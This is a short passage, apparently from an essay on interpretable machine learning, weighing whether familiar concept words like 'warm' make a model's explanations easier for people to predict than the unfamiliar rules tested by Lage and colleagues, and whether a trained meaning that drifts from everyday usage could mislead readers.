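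Familiar words might reduce some of these difficulties. Readers of the alien rules had to learn each new concept, whereas everyone already knows what "warm" means. If the model's curve matches that meaning, people may be able to make a rough prediction without looking up the definition. Lage and colleagues did not test familiar concepts and suggest that later studies should. If training has moved the curve away from that meaning, familiarity could make readers faster but less accurate, because they would see no reason to check the definition.
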